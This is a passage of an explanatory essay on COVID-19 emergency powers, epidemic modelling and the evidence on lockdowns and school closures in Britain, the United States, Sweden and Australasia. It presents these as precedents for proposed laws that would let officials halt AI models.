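# Pandemic emergency policy as a precedent for governing AI and other fast-moving technologies

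## How emergency powers and expert advice worked in the pandemic

In early 2020 a new coronavirus, SARS-CoV-2, spread from China to most of the world. Governments responded to the disease it causes, COVID-19, with restrictions that few living people had experienced. They closed schools and businesses, told healthy people to stay at home, and later required masks and, in some places, vaccination. Ministers and governors did much of this under emergency powers and on the advice of scientists. Courts, public inquiries and researchers have since examined those decisions, and their findings now figure in the debate over artificial intelligence (AI). Legislators in 2026 are considering laws that would let officials halt the training or use of an AI model, and supporters and opponents of such laws both cite the pandemic. This section defines the terms needed to follow their arguments and explains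 how scientific estimates became rules that police could enforce.

### The terms

An *emergency power* is a legal authority that lets an executive, such as a minister or a governor, act faster or further than ordinary law allows during a declared emergency. *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), a report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, describes an early English example. On 10 February 2020, new regulations allowed officials to screen travellers who arrived with symptoms and to detain those who had the virus. The Health Secretary, Matt Hancock, activated these powers by declaration the same day.

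The *trigger* is the finding or event that the law requires before anyone may use the power. Triggers can be loose. In Texas, a governor may act on a "disaster", which state law defines as actual or imminent widespread or severe harm to people or property from any natural or man-made cause. Boucek, Greenberg and colleagues (2021) point out in *Checks, Balances, and Emergencies* that New York's definition is almost word for word the same. They wrote it for a project of the Federalist Society, an American association of conservative and libertarian lawyers.

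A *sunset clause* ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The UK's Coronavirus Act 2020 had two, according to the Institute for Government, a London think tank: some of its powers expired after two years, and Parliament had to review others every six months. The six-monthly vote was a concession to MPs who did not want to hand over the powers for the full two years, as the Hansard Society's *Coronavirus Act renewal* explains. The House of Commons voted to keep the powers in September 2020 and March 2021.

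The remaining terms describe what governments did with their powers. A *non-pharmaceutical intervention* is any measure against an epidemic other than drugs and vaccines. It can be purely advisory. On 16 March 2020, for example, the UK government asked people with symptoms to isolate, their households to quarantine and everyone to keep their distance, with no penalty for refusing. A *mandate* is a rule enforced by a legal penalty or by exclusion from work, school or public places. Ministers imposed one in England on 15 June 2020, when they required face coverings on public transport. An *expert-led mandate* takes its content and main justification from a scientific or technical advisory body. A *lockdown* is a legal order that requires people to stay at home, closes most businesses and bans most gatherings, such as the one that took effect in England on 26 March 2020.

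### From model to fine: the English lockdown of March 2020

The Inquiry's documents show how that order began with epidemic models. An epidemic model is a set of equations or a computer simulation that tracks how infection spreads through a population. The results depend heavily on the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. The epidemic grows when R is above one and shrinks when it is below one. Modellers can then estimate how hospital admissions would change if, for example, schools closed or households with a sick member stayed at home.

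Teams at Imperial College London, the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine and other universities each had their own models and brought the results to SPI-M-O, a committee of modellers who compared them, challenged them and agreed a joint statement. On 16 March the committee issued a statement on social and behavioural interventions, and on 20 March it issued another on the state and likely course of the outbreak (SPI-M-O, 2020).

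These statements went to the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, chaired it, with Chris Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer for England, as co-chair. More than 350 scientists contributed to its work over 105 meetings between January 2020 and February 2022. SAGE's remit covered science but not policymaking. Officials sent it questions, its minutes recorded a single consensus view, and the two chairs took its advice to ministers.

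Politics also influenced the scientific advice. John Edmunds, one of the modellers, told the Inquiry that SPI-M-O had been slow to model lockdown in detail because he could not tell whether such radical measures were politically acceptable. So the evidence that reached ministers in early March partly reflected the modellers' guesses about what would be politically acceptable.

Ministers could consider measures that the scientists had not recommended. A decision paper from the days before 16 March, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) later published, included for discussion two interventions, on school closures and mass gatherings, that SAGE did not advise adopting at that point. Within days the Cabinet Office asked SAGE for the science on tighter distancing, up to a lockdown of London, which led to the paper *SAGE discussion on London lockdown* (2020).

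By 23 March the position had worsened. In *SAGE 18 minutes* (2020), the record of that day's meeting, the scientists put R at 2.6 to 2.8 and estimated that the number of intensive-care patients was doubling every three to four days. They thought that within ten days London's cases could exceed what the National Health Service (NHS) could handle. At that rate of growth, the number of intensive-care patients would rise roughly six- to tenfold in the same period. To bring R below one, transmission would have to fall by more than 62 per cent if R was 2.6 (1 − 1/2.6 ≈ 0.62), or 64 per cent if it was 2.8. The scientists were unsure whether people were keeping apart enough. They wanted less contact with friends and relatives from other households, and less in shops.

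The minutes contain no recommendation of a legal order, but Vallance and Whitty also regularly briefed the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, in person. Hallett concluded that all four governments of the UK had received clear and compelling advice to impose a mandatory lockdown.

Johnson announced it that evening, explaining in the UK government's *Prime Minister's statement on coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020) that if too many people fell seriously ill at once, the NHS could not treat them, and more would die, of other illnesses as well as of the virus. He and his ministers made the decision. As Vallance told the Inquiry, "science advisers advise and ministers decide". Ministers often described this differently at the time. At 15 of the 30 government press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020, a speaker used some version of the phrase "following the science". Hallett criticised the phrase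 for obscuring who was accountable, since ministers also had to weigh economic, social and political effects on which SAGE did not advise.

Ministers had to choose a legal basis for the measures announced on television. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 covers emergencies in general, including epidemics, but ministers can use it only if there is an emergency, existing law is inadequate and the need is urgent. Regulations under the Act lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days unless the government renews them. On 2 March the government's emergency committee, COBR, had ruled out using the Act, reasoning that there was still time to pass a bill. A briefing for Johnson added the political reason that resorting to the Act would "signal lack of grip".

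Ministers imposed England's lockdown under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, not the new Coronavirus Act. Section 45C of the 1984 Act allows them to make regulations against the spread of infectious disease. In urgent cases, the regulations take effect at once and Parliament has 28 days to approve them. The strict conditions of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 were part of the reason ministers used the 1984 Act, which gave Parliament less opportunity to intervene than the 2004 Act would have.

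Hancock signed the UK government's *The Health Protection (Coronavirus, Restrictions) (England) Regulations 2020* at 1.00 p.m. on 26 March. They took effect immediately, and Parliament received them at 2.30 p.m. The preamble cited a "serious and imminent threat to public health" and stated that, in Hancock's opinion, the urgency made it necessary to act without Parliament's prior approval. Regulation 6 barred people from leaving home "without reasonable excuse" and listed thirteen excuses, including buying food, exercise, medical care and work that could not reasonably be done from home. Regulation 7 banned public gatherings of more than two people, with exceptions. Hancock had to review the need for the restrictions every 21 days and lift any he considered no longer necessary. The regulations were set to expire after six months.

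The police were mainly responsible for enforcement. An officer could direct people to go home, or take them there, using reasonable force if necessary. The fixed penalty for a first offence was £60, or £30 if paid within two weeks. It doubled with each further offence, reaching a maximum of £960 at the fifth. Officers also had to work out which instructions were law. The instruction to stay at home had no legal force in England between Johnson's broadcast on 23 March and the afternoon of 26 March. Confusion between advice and law persisted, and in some cases made enforcement practically impossible or legally uncertain, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*.

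### The American arrangement

In the United States, public health advice and emergency orders came from different levels of government. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, mostly issued guidance. State governors issued the orders to stay at home and close businesses, and they could adopt, alter or disregard the CDC's guidance.

Their authority came from emergency management acts, which every state has. Boucek and colleagues report that the governor usually declares the emergency, in most states without anyone's consent, and often decides how long it lasts. During the emergency, the governor can restrict movement, suspend statutes and in effect write new rules. Many legislatures can end the whole emergency but cannot cancel individual orders. In 2021, when Boucek and colleagues wrote, legislatures in Hawaii, Ohio, Vermont and Washington lacked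 the power to end an emergency.

Boucek and colleagues argue that the use of these acts in 2020 had no American precedent. Quarantine powers had traditionally required probable cause to believe that a particular person or place was infected. By their account, legislatures were the ones that closed businesses in the influenza pandemic of 1918. No governor before 2020 had tried to shut down entire industries. They advocate tighter limits, and their history serves that case, but the legal structure they describe is set out in statute.

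### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about these measures often slide between three questions: whether a measure works, whether compelling it adds anything, and who may decide.

Judging whether a measure works means comparing what happened with the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened without the measure. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so researchers have to estimate it from models or from places that acted differently. SAGE faced this difficulty early on, and on 23 March it recorded "significant uncertainty" about how the measures already in place had affected case numbers. The comparison must also include the harms a measure causes, and at the same meeting the scientists asked for estimates of the deaths that the restrictions themselves might cause.

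Judging compulsion requires a different comparison, with advice and the changes frightened people make voluntarily, which can be large. Over the weekend before the lockdown, passenger numbers at London's transport hubs were already down by 80 to 90 per cent. Shops and food outlets saw a smaller drop, and the number of people in London's parks had trebled. An estimate that credited the legal order with the whole fall in contact since early March would include changes that came before it. But the crowded parks suggest that advice had left some contact for a law to prevent. Sweden is the usual test case because, as Grogan and Donald note, it relied on non-binding recommendations where other countries legislated. The distinction also applies to smaller measures, since a trial showing that masks reduce infection would not show that fining people without masks reduces it further.

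Whether a legislature or official has the authority to impose an emergency rule does not depend on whether the rule works, so infection rates cannot be used to determine who may decide. When courts limited some emergency orders, they were often ruling on that authority, not on whether the orders were effective.

The legal scholar Joelle Grogan (2022), in *COVID-19, The Rule of Law and Democracy*, describes how much influence advisers could have. South Africa's government said that it followed its advisory committees 95 per cent of the time, though it had no duty to. In the Netherlands, epidemiologists directed the introduction of measures that restricted protest and worship. Grogan objects that voters cannot remove such experts, and that virologists and epidemiologists have no special knowledge of schooling, poverty or domestic violence, all of which the measures affected. She would still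 use these experts, but wants governments to publish their reasoning and consult a wider range of disciplines. She concedes that wider consultation may come too late to shape the first response to a crisis.

### Two lessons for technology

Opponents of emergency powers over AI argue that experts and officials overreached in the pandemic, so legislators should resist similar new powers. Boucek and colleagues, who make the pandemic part of this argument, fear that a governor who has used a loosely worded power once will use it again for ordinary politics. Their example is Andrew Cuomo of New York, who declared a gun violence emergency two weeks after ending the one for COVID-19 and directed over $138 million to crime and jobs programmes without the legislature. They would limit emergency powers to problems that a legislature is unable, not merely unwilling, to address in time.

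Supporters of such powers argue that governments acted too late, and that the authority to act should exist before anyone needs it. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry summed up the British response as "too little, too late". It found that lockdown should have come a week earlier, and that with earlier restrictions a mandatory lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary. On this view, a legislature that starts drafting only after a dangerous AI system has appeared would repeat the mistake. The Inquiry also recommended time limits on emergency powers and regular reports to Parliament on how ministers use them.

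## The first lockdowns: what they were meant to prevent and what they achieved

Ministers ordered the first lockdown because they expected hospitals to fail without it. Officials had been working with figures that suggested this since the start of March. On 1 March, NHS England and NHS Improvement assumed in *Covid-19 Modelling Workshop Results* (2020) that the virus would infect 49 million people in England, 81 per cent of the population, and that 3.9 million would need a hospital bed. A day later, according to the journalists Grey and MacAskill, the government's pandemic modelling committee warned of more than 500,000 deaths. Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London released the best-known version of the estimate on 16 March, in the paper now known as Report 9.

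### How Report 9 reached its numbers

*Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) adapted the team's earlier simulation of pandemic influenza. The model simulated individual people, who each lived in a household and had some contact with strangers nearby. Many also went to a school or workplace of realistic size. About a third of transmission took place at home, a third in schools and workplaces, and a third elsewhere.

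The team then gave the simulated virus the properties they thought SARS-CoV-2 had. They assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others, and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. Of those infected, 4.4 per cent would need hospital care and 0.9 per cent would die. The risk of death ranged from 0.002 per cent in children under ten to 9.3 per cent in people over 80. These severity figures came from early Chinese cases, and the overall death rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.4 to 1.4 per cent.

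With no measures at all, 81 per cent of the population would catch the virus, and about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. As a rough check on the British figure, a death rate of 0.9 per cent among 81 per cent of 65 million people gives about 470,000 deaths. The 510,000 figure left out the extra deaths that would follow once hospitals were full, although demand for critical care would peak at more than 30 times the supply.

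Ferguson and colleagues compared *mitigation*, which slows an epidemic without stopping it so that immunity builds up while fewer people are ill at once, with *suppression*, which pushes the reproduction number below one. The best mitigation package they found combined isolating people with symptoms, quarantining their households and keeping the over-70s apart from others. They projected that it would halve deaths, but that about 250,000 people in Great Britain would still die and hospitals would need at least eight times the beds they could provide. They concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time".

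The table shows some of their results for Great Britain over two years. In these runs, distancing for the whole population starts when new intensive care cases pass 100 a week and stops when they fall to 25 a week.

| Initial R | Deaths with no measures | Deaths with isolation, household quarantine and general distancing | Deaths with the same measures plus school and university closures | Share of time under distancing, all measures |
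|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 410,000 | 47,000 | 8,300 | 61% |
| 2.2 | 460,000 | 61,000 | 10,000 | 66% |
| 2.4 | 510,000 | 87,000 | 13,000 | 77% |
| 2.6 | 550,000 | 110,000 | 16,000 | 84% |

The last column shows why the proposal was so drastic. Infections would rebound whenever people resumed normal contact, so distancing would have to continue, on and off, until a vaccine arrived, which might take 18 months or more. The team did not assess the ethics or economics of the proposal, but they expected its social and economic effects to be "profound" and stressed that nobody had tried anything so disruptive for so long.

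Even the team's strictest package was milder than the order England received. "General distancing" cut contacts at work by a quarter and other contacts outside the home by three quarters. The paper describes a complete lockdown as a further step that would also keep people from going to work. The team estimated what would follow if contact fell by a given amount, but did not assess whether advice could achieve that or whether it would take police and fines.

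### Why 510,000 people did not die

Ferguson and colleagues projected 510,000 deaths in "the (unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour". Critics often treat this as a failed forecast, but people began to avoid one another and governments intervened, so the actual death toll can't show that the projection was wrong.

Readers have also mistaken the timing of the projected deaths. *Report 9* projected that deaths would peak in about three months and that critical-care beds would run out in the second week of April. *COVID-19: Rethinking the Lockdown Groupthink*, a critique of lockdowns, misdated the full 510,000 and 2.2 million deaths to mid-April.

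Official planning figures for deaths changed with the conditions they assumed. On 25 March the UK government's *Planning assumptions for the UK RWC scenario* (2020) gave a reasonable worst case of 65,000 deaths by September, assuming that restrictions were in place but people followed them poorly. Four days later its *Reasonable Worst Case Planning Scenario* (2020) put first-wave deaths from 30 March onwards at 50,000. The second figure was lower because it described a country with restrictions over a shorter period, not because the virus had become milder.

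By the same logic, defenders of the model cannot claim that events proved it right. Outsiders can still test its parts. Ferguson's team released the files behind the tables, *CovidSim Report 9*, with a certificate from an independent code check. The certificate shows that the computation is repeatable, but it does not test the assumptions. The suppression scenarios are closer to what happened, and their results look too optimistic. Across every trigger and reproduction number that the team tried, the highest projected two-year death toll with all measures in force was 48,000 for the whole of Great Britain. England alone had about that many deaths by July 2020. The comparison is loose because Britain did not follow the modelled triggers, but it counts against the idea that the team only overestimated the danger.

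Subtracting the actual deaths from the unmitigated figure and crediting government with the whole difference is misleading, because voluntary caution accounts for part of it.

### The price of a week

Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially. If they double every *d* days, waiting a week multiplies them by 2^(7/*d*). That is a factor of about five if the doubling time is three days, and 3.4 if it is four. The planners' scenario of 29 March used 3.3 days, which gives 4.4.

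*Report 9* implied that cases doubled about every five days, based on 2.4 new infections from each case and an average of 6.5 days between one infection and the next. At that rate, a week's delay multiplies cases by 2.6. A week after the report, SAGE settled on a shorter doubling time of three to four days, which meant that a week's delay would multiply cases by about 3.4 to 5. Ministers also could not see the effect of a new measure immediately. Ferguson and colleagues estimated that hospital numbers would take two to three weeks to change, because people fall ill some days after infection and need hospital care some days after that.

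The fivefold figure is an upper limit for deaths because it assumes that nothing slows the virus during the week. Studies that simulate the English epidemic with earlier measures find smaller but still large effects. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* modelled introducing both the voluntary and the compulsory measures a week earlier. Confirmed cases by 1 June were 74 per cent lower, close to a fourfold difference, and there were 34,000 fewer deaths. Full lockdown could have lasted 35 days instead of 69 because it would have started from a lower peak. An early lockdown may therefore restrict people for less time in total, which complicates the common view that saving lives means giving up more liberty.

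*Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock et al., 2021) is the source of the estimate that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry later adopted. In its model of England, locking down a week earlier reduced first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600 (95 per cent credible interval 15,900 to 38,400), while locking down a week later raised them to 132,800. Another week's delay would therefore have added about 84,000 deaths, compared with about 23,000 for the week before, because infections were growing exponentially. Deaths would have risen proportionally most in the regions that the virus reached last, with an increase of 248 per cent in the North East and Yorkshire compared with 117 per cent in London, though these regional estimates are very uncertain.

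Knock and colleagues added a warning that is seldom quoted with their headline number. Fewer infections in spring leave more people susceptible in autumn, so an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the government had also brought its autumn measures forward.

### The Inquiry's verdict

Heather Hallett's report for the Inquiry, published in November 2025, blamed ministers for wasting February 2020. According to the executive summary, reprinted in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), neither the Cabinet nor the emergency committee COBR met during the mid-February school holiday, and Johnson first chaired COBR on 2 March.

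The scientists were partly responsible for the delay. In early March SAGE was still advising the government to delay restrictions until nearer the peak. Its members worried that restrictions would cause social and economic harm, and Whitty and Vallance feared that the public would tire of them and stop complying. Hallett found that this idea of "behavioural fatigue" had no basis in behavioural science. The plan became untenable on 13 March, when SAGE concluded that there were several times more cases than it had thought and that even isolation and distancing would not keep the NHS from being overwhelmed.

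This part of the record fits neither political lesson neatly, because a government that did exactly as its scientists recommended in the first days of March would have waited. In a statement reported by the BBC, Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser at the time, complained that the Inquiry had hidden how wrong the experts were, since they "advised against any serious restrictions". Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two researchers who have long criticised lockdowns, came close to the same point from the other side of the debate. Their *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published* (2025) objected that Hallett never asked why the advisers had accepted behavioural fatigue so uncritically.

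The Independent reported that an earlier inquiry by MPs had concluded that the government's first policy "amounted in practice" to seeking herd immunity. According to Hallett, however, ministers did not aim to spread the virus, but they and their advisers considered a large wave of infection inevitable and expected it to lead to immunity.

Hallett rejected the claim that the March lockdown was wrong in principle, and said in her statement on the report that the Inquiry "does not advocate for national lockdowns". David Paton, an economist at Nottingham University Business School, wrote in UnHerd (2025) that this contradicts her regret that lockdown came too late. The two positions can be consistent. She thought lockdown was the best option left by 16 March, but that milder restrictions some weeks earlier might have avoided the need for one. Her claim about milder restrictions has much weaker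 support, however. She had a published model of the effect of imposing the measures a week earlier, but for the milder restrictions she had only a judgement, which she hedged with "conceivably".

She applied the same reasoning to the autumn. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's short summary of the report, a brief "circuit breaker" in late September or early October could have shortened the English lockdown of November 2020 or perhaps prevented it. Scotland, which brought in strict local measures quickly, avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. None of the four governments had planned in spring how to leave lockdown or prepared properly for a second wave.

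### The dispute over 23,000 deaths

The executive summary said that modelling "has established" that a lockdown on or just after 16 March would have reduced first-wave deaths in England by 48 per cent, or about 23,000. The Inquiry repeated the number in its press release, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), and news coverage led with it. In February 2026 the statistics regulator objected, making two criticisms in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* (Humpherson, 2026).

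The words "established" and "would have been" overstated the certainty a model can provide. If the total of 48,600 deaths is held fixed, the credible interval that Knock and colleagues gave puts the number of deaths avoided between about 10,000 and 33,000, and that range does not account for doubts about the model's assumptions.

The other criticism matters more for judging what compulsion achieved. The executive summary credited the whole effect to the mandatory lockdown, but Ferguson confirmed to the regulator that the modelled scenario had brought both the legal lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March forward by a week. The figure of 23,000 is therefore an estimate of the combined effect of acting earlier on both, and it can't be used to work out how much the legal order would have contributed.

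Connah (2026), the Inquiry's secretary, replied the same day. He accepted that "established" was too definitive and pointed out that the body of the report uses "estimated" and "could have". He also noted that the published paper had not made its scenario clear. He stood by the conclusion, which he said rested on all the evidence, written and oral. A witness writing on allAfrica confirms that most witnesses wanted lockdown a week earlier, while Hancock said three weeks. This shows how far witnesses agreed, but many of them had taken part in the decisions or advised on them, and their agreement is not an independent estimate of the effect.

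Heneghan and Jefferson went further than the regulator. They argued that the Inquiry had passed off speculative modelling as historical fact, as reported in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026). Humpherson's letter supports their criticism of the wording, but he said explicitly that he did not question the Inquiry's conclusions on timing.

### Were infections already falling?

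Simon Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh, posed a deeper challenge to the March order when he found that fatal COVID-19 infections were probably in decline before the full lockdown began on 24 March. In *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* (2021), he used daily death counts and the known spread of times from infection to death to estimate when people who later died had caught the virus.

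Knock and colleagues disagree. In their model, only the national lockdown brought the reproduction number reliably below one. The two analyses are hard to reconcile because the dispute is over a few days, and the time between infection and death varies widely between patients.

Paton takes Wood's result to mean that there was no exponential growth left for the lockdown to stop. But official advice to keep apart had been in place since 16 March, a week before the lockdown, and the government closed schools, pubs and restaurants from 20 March. Wood himself took his result to suggest a larger role for measures short of full lockdown. If the result is right, it weakens the case for the stay-at-home order in particular and strengthens the case for the earlier measures.

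Ministers could not have known any of this on 23 March. Hospital numbers lag infections, so the effect of the 16 March advice would have become visible only in early April. Hallett's best argument for acting sooner is that it would have left time to find out whether milder measures worked.

*Estimating time-dependent contact*, which modelled the epidemic on the island of Ireland, found that starting lockdowns one or two weeks earlier would in most cases have substantially reduced hospital admissions. Starting the second lockdown a week earlier, however, would have made no clear difference. Contacts were already falling before it began, and they stayed higher during it than during the first or third.

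### Orders, fear and the choice of comparison

The most cited estimate in favour of lockdowns came from another Imperial team. Seth Flaxman and colleagues (2020) studied eleven European countries up to early May. They inferred the reproduction number from reported deaths because, as *A comparative analysis of the effects of containment policies* explains, they considered deaths more reliable than case counts. They then compared the outcome with a scenario in which the reproduction number had never fallen, and concluded that interventions had averted 3.1 million deaths and that lockdown had cut transmission by 81 per cent. According to *The coronavirus response*, the Belgian state soon used the article in court to argue that its policy had saved 120,000 lives.

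Much of that result comes from the study's design. The model allowed transmission to change only on the dates when governments introduced a measure, so it attributed to those measures any reduction that came from frightened people changing their behavior on their own. Lockdown usually came last, within days of the other measures, and the model attributed most of the reduction to it. The study reports that it could not separate the effects of the other measures. In Sweden, which had no lockdown, the same method found a similarly steep fall in transmission and attributed it to a ban on public events.

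Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, raised a different objection: the reproduction number falls by itself as people become immune. This happens in any epidemic, but it explains little of the fall in spring 2020. Antibody surveys suggested that only about 6 per cent of people in England had had the virus by July, which would lower the reproduction number by about 6 per cent. Changes in behaviour are the stronger rival explanation.

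Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson, economists at the University of Chicago, measured the effect of lockdown orders on visits to businesses in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2020). They used mobile phone records of visits to more than two million American businesses, and compared businesses of the same kind in the same commuting area but under different local rules. Their customers faced much the same outbreak, so any difference in visits was probably due to the rules. Total visits fell by about 60 per cent, and legal restrictions accounted for only 7 percentage points of that fall. Visits had started to fall before the orders, and they fell further where more people had died nearby.

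Sceptics often cite this study, but it also limits their own case. If orders kept few people at home who would otherwise have gone out, they also caused only a small part of the economic damage. UnHerd (2024) quoted the Inquiry's first report as saying that lockdown was "in part" responsible for a 25 per cent drop in British GDP between February and April 2020. Paton and the Brownstone Institute's *They've Learned Nothing* fault Hallett for never setting such losses against the lives saved, and they are right that she attempts no full accounting. Any such accounting has to use the same split between fear and lockdown for the economic losses as for the lives saved. Goolsbee and Syverson measured shopping, though, and orders may have more effect on private gatherings or large workplaces.

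Paton prefers a meta-analysis, which pools the results of other studies and estimates that lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3 per cent. The figure matches one in a review that the economists Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke first circulated in January 2022 and later revised. They asked how many more deaths compulsory measures had prevented in the spring of 2020 than recommendations alone would have. They excluded studies that, like Flaxman's, compare the real epidemic with a simulated one.

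Critics of Herby and his co-authors, including Flaxman, objected to several of these choices. Herby and his co-authors count any compulsory measure, even a mask rule, as a "lockdown". In the first version, one study carried most of the weight in the main average. Excluding epidemic models also leaves mainly studies that correlate the strictness of policy with deaths across countries or states. Because governments impose strict policies when an outbreak is already bad, those policies look useless or even harmful in such studies. The same problem affects another study, in *Health Economics*, which Paton quotes and which found no lower excess deaths in countries that acted earlier.

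The 3.1 million figure estimates the effect of everything that changed that spring, while the 3 per cent figure estimates the effect of compulsion alone. The two numbers would therefore be very different even if both studies were perfect.

Christopher Ruhm, an economist at the University of Virginia, studied a longer period in *US State Restrictions and Excess COVID-19 Pandemic Deaths* (2024), comparing American states between July 2020 and June 2022 and adjusting for differences in their populations. He estimated that excess deaths would have been 10 to 21 per cent below the 1.18 million that occurred if every state had adopted restrictions like those of the ten strictest, and 13 to 17 per cent higher if all had copied the ten most lenient. This effect is much larger than 3 per cent, but his period starts after the first stay-at-home orders had ended, and his measure of strictness includes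 rules on masks and vaccination. His study supports the claim that state mandates as a package saved lives, but it provides little evidence about the lockdowns of March and April 2020. He also found that some measures, including school closures, probably brought little benefit relative to their drawbacks.

### *In Covid's Wake*

*In Covid's Wake* (2025), by the Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, is the most discussed sceptical book on the American response. It argues that governments abandoned what their own planners had thought before 2020. Macedo and Lee cite reviews such as the World Health Organization's 2019 review of measures against pandemic influenza, which rated the evidence for most of the measures as weak and warned of the social harm they could cause. On their account, officials copied China's measures because they feared disaster and the measures seemed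 to have worked there, not because new evidence had arrived. They say officials then treated doubters as irresponsible.

Non-pharmaceutical interventions had been a standard part of pandemic planning since 2004, according to the UK government's *chapter 8 non pharmaceutical interventions*, a technical report by officials, though Britain had not needed them at scale in the 2009 influenza pandemic. *Report 9* itself cited American cities that closed schools, churches and bars in 1918 and had lower mortality overall. The Inquiry and its sceptics agree that planners had not prepared to keep a whole population at home for months. Weak evidence for a measure, however, does not show that it fails. The planners of 2019 had influenza in mind, and by mid-March 2020 it was clear from hospitals in northern Italy how much harm this virus could do.

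Macedo and Lee also find no meaningful difference in COVID-19 mortality between Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning states before vaccines arrived, even though the Democratic-leaning states kept stay-at-home orders much longer on average. A mortality gap opened only afterwards, as vaccination rates diverged.

That comparison deserves weight because advocates of strict rules had predicted a visible difference, but it only compares totals. The virus reached New York and New Jersey early and killed tens of thousands of people there, many of them infected before any order could have helped, and those deaths raise the strict states' totals. Phone data also show that people in lenient states stayed at home when deaths rose, so behavior differed less between the two groups than their laws did. Ruhm's adjusted estimates are the best available response, but they leave the early orders largely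 untested. The comparison still shows that any effect of longer orders was too small to stand out from the other influences on the totals.

### Sweden

Sweden, the usual test case for whether compulsion was needed, combined advice with bans on large gatherings and visits to care homes. *The unseen toll* (Ege, Mellace and Menon, 2023) compares Sweden with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of countries that did lock down, chosen to resemble Sweden beforehand. From the end of February to the end of September 2020, Sweden reduced movement less than the mix did and had more deaths. Up to about 4,411 of its 46,554 deaths from all causes in that period could have been avoided.

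That is 9 per cent of deaths from all causes. Sweden had recorded just under 6,000 deaths from COVID-19 by then, so on this estimate a lockdown would have prevented up to three quarters of them. That is far more than Herby's 3 per cent, though both estimates are meant to isolate the effect of compulsion. Neither is conclusive. The Swedish result depends heavily on which countries make up the imaginary Sweden, and Stockholm had imported many infections from Alpine ski resorts at the end of February, which could have made its epidemic worse than its neighbours' whatever the law.

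Paton emphasises the longer run. Sweden had one of the lowest rates of excess mortality in western Europe over the whole pandemic, and he recalls that the Imperial modellers had predicted unprecedented losses there without a lockdown. Sweden's record is strong evidence that a rich country could avoid catastrophe without confining people to their homes. It is weaker evidence that lockdowns were useless elsewhere, because Swedes changed their behaviour a good deal on advice alone, many live by themselves, and trust in public authorities is high.

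Sweden's Corona Commission judged in its final report of February 2022 that the country was fundamentally right to rely on advice and voluntary action rather than a stay-at-home order, and that citizens had kept more of their freedom than people in many other countries. But it also found that the government acted too late and too weakly in February and March 2020. It thought temporary closures of restaurants, shopping centres and other indoor venues would have been justified in March, and that the government had left too much to its Public Health Agency.

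### New Zealand and Australia

New Zealand acted much earlier in its epidemic than Britain. It closed its border to almost all foreigners on 19 March and went into a strict lockdown on 25 March, before anyone in the country had died of COVID-19. It aimed for elimination, a form of suppression that reduces local cases to zero and keeps them there with quarantine at the border. By June people could go to work, school and concerts without restrictions. Most New Zealanders were vaccinated before they were first exposed to the virus, so the infections that the lockdown postponed were far less deadly.

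The first report of New Zealand's Royal Commission on COVID-19, published in November 2024, concluded that elimination had worked and saved many lives. It was more critical of the later response, finding that the government had given too little thought to how elimination would end. Auckland spent more than three months in lockdown in the second half of 2021 as the Delta variant spread. The commissioners described a loss of trust and social cohesion that outlasted the restrictions.

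Australia followed a similar course, with closed borders, low mortality before vaccination and long lockdowns in some cities, especially Melbourne. The federal government's COVID-19 Response Inquiry reported in October 2024 that early and decisive action had saved lives. Its terms of reference excluded decisions that the states had taken on their own, including the longest lockdowns, so it did not assess whether Melbourne's lockdowns were worth it.

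Unlike Britain by the middle of March, both countries had few infections and sea borders that they could close before the virus had spread widely. Their results show that a lockdown can achieve a great deal when it begins at a few hundred cases and the government can keep new ones out. We can only guess whether Britain could have done the same in February, since it had neither the tests to find its cases nor the quarantine facilities to hold arrivals. The Australian panel found that trust in government had fallen, partly because officials had not explained the evidence behind their restrictions, and that the public would probably not accept many of those measures again.

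## School closures: a cost outside the advisers' remit

By April 2020, 173 countries had closed their schools, affecting 84 per cent of the world's pupils (Fukumoto, McClean and Nakagawa, 2021, *No causal effect of school closures in Japan*). *COVID-19 and School Closures* reports that all 50 American states closed schools within ten days in March 2020, sending 57 million pupils home. Children faced the least danger from the virus but bore most of the burden of the closures.

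The case for closing schools depends on when the decision was made. In March 2020, nobody knew how much children spread the virus. By autumn, several countries had reopened their schools or had never closed them, and researchers could study the results.

### The decision of March 2020

On 17 March the British government's modelling committee, SPI-M-O, set out its evidence in *Consensus view on the impact of school closures on COVID-19* (2020). Most of that evidence came from influenza. In 2009 the summer holiday had interrupted transmission enough to split the UK's influenza epidemic into two waves. The committee expected a smaller effect this time, partly because adults had no immunity to the new virus, so schools would account for a smaller share of infections. It thought an infected child might be 25 to 75 per cent as likely as an adult to pass on the virus during a contact.

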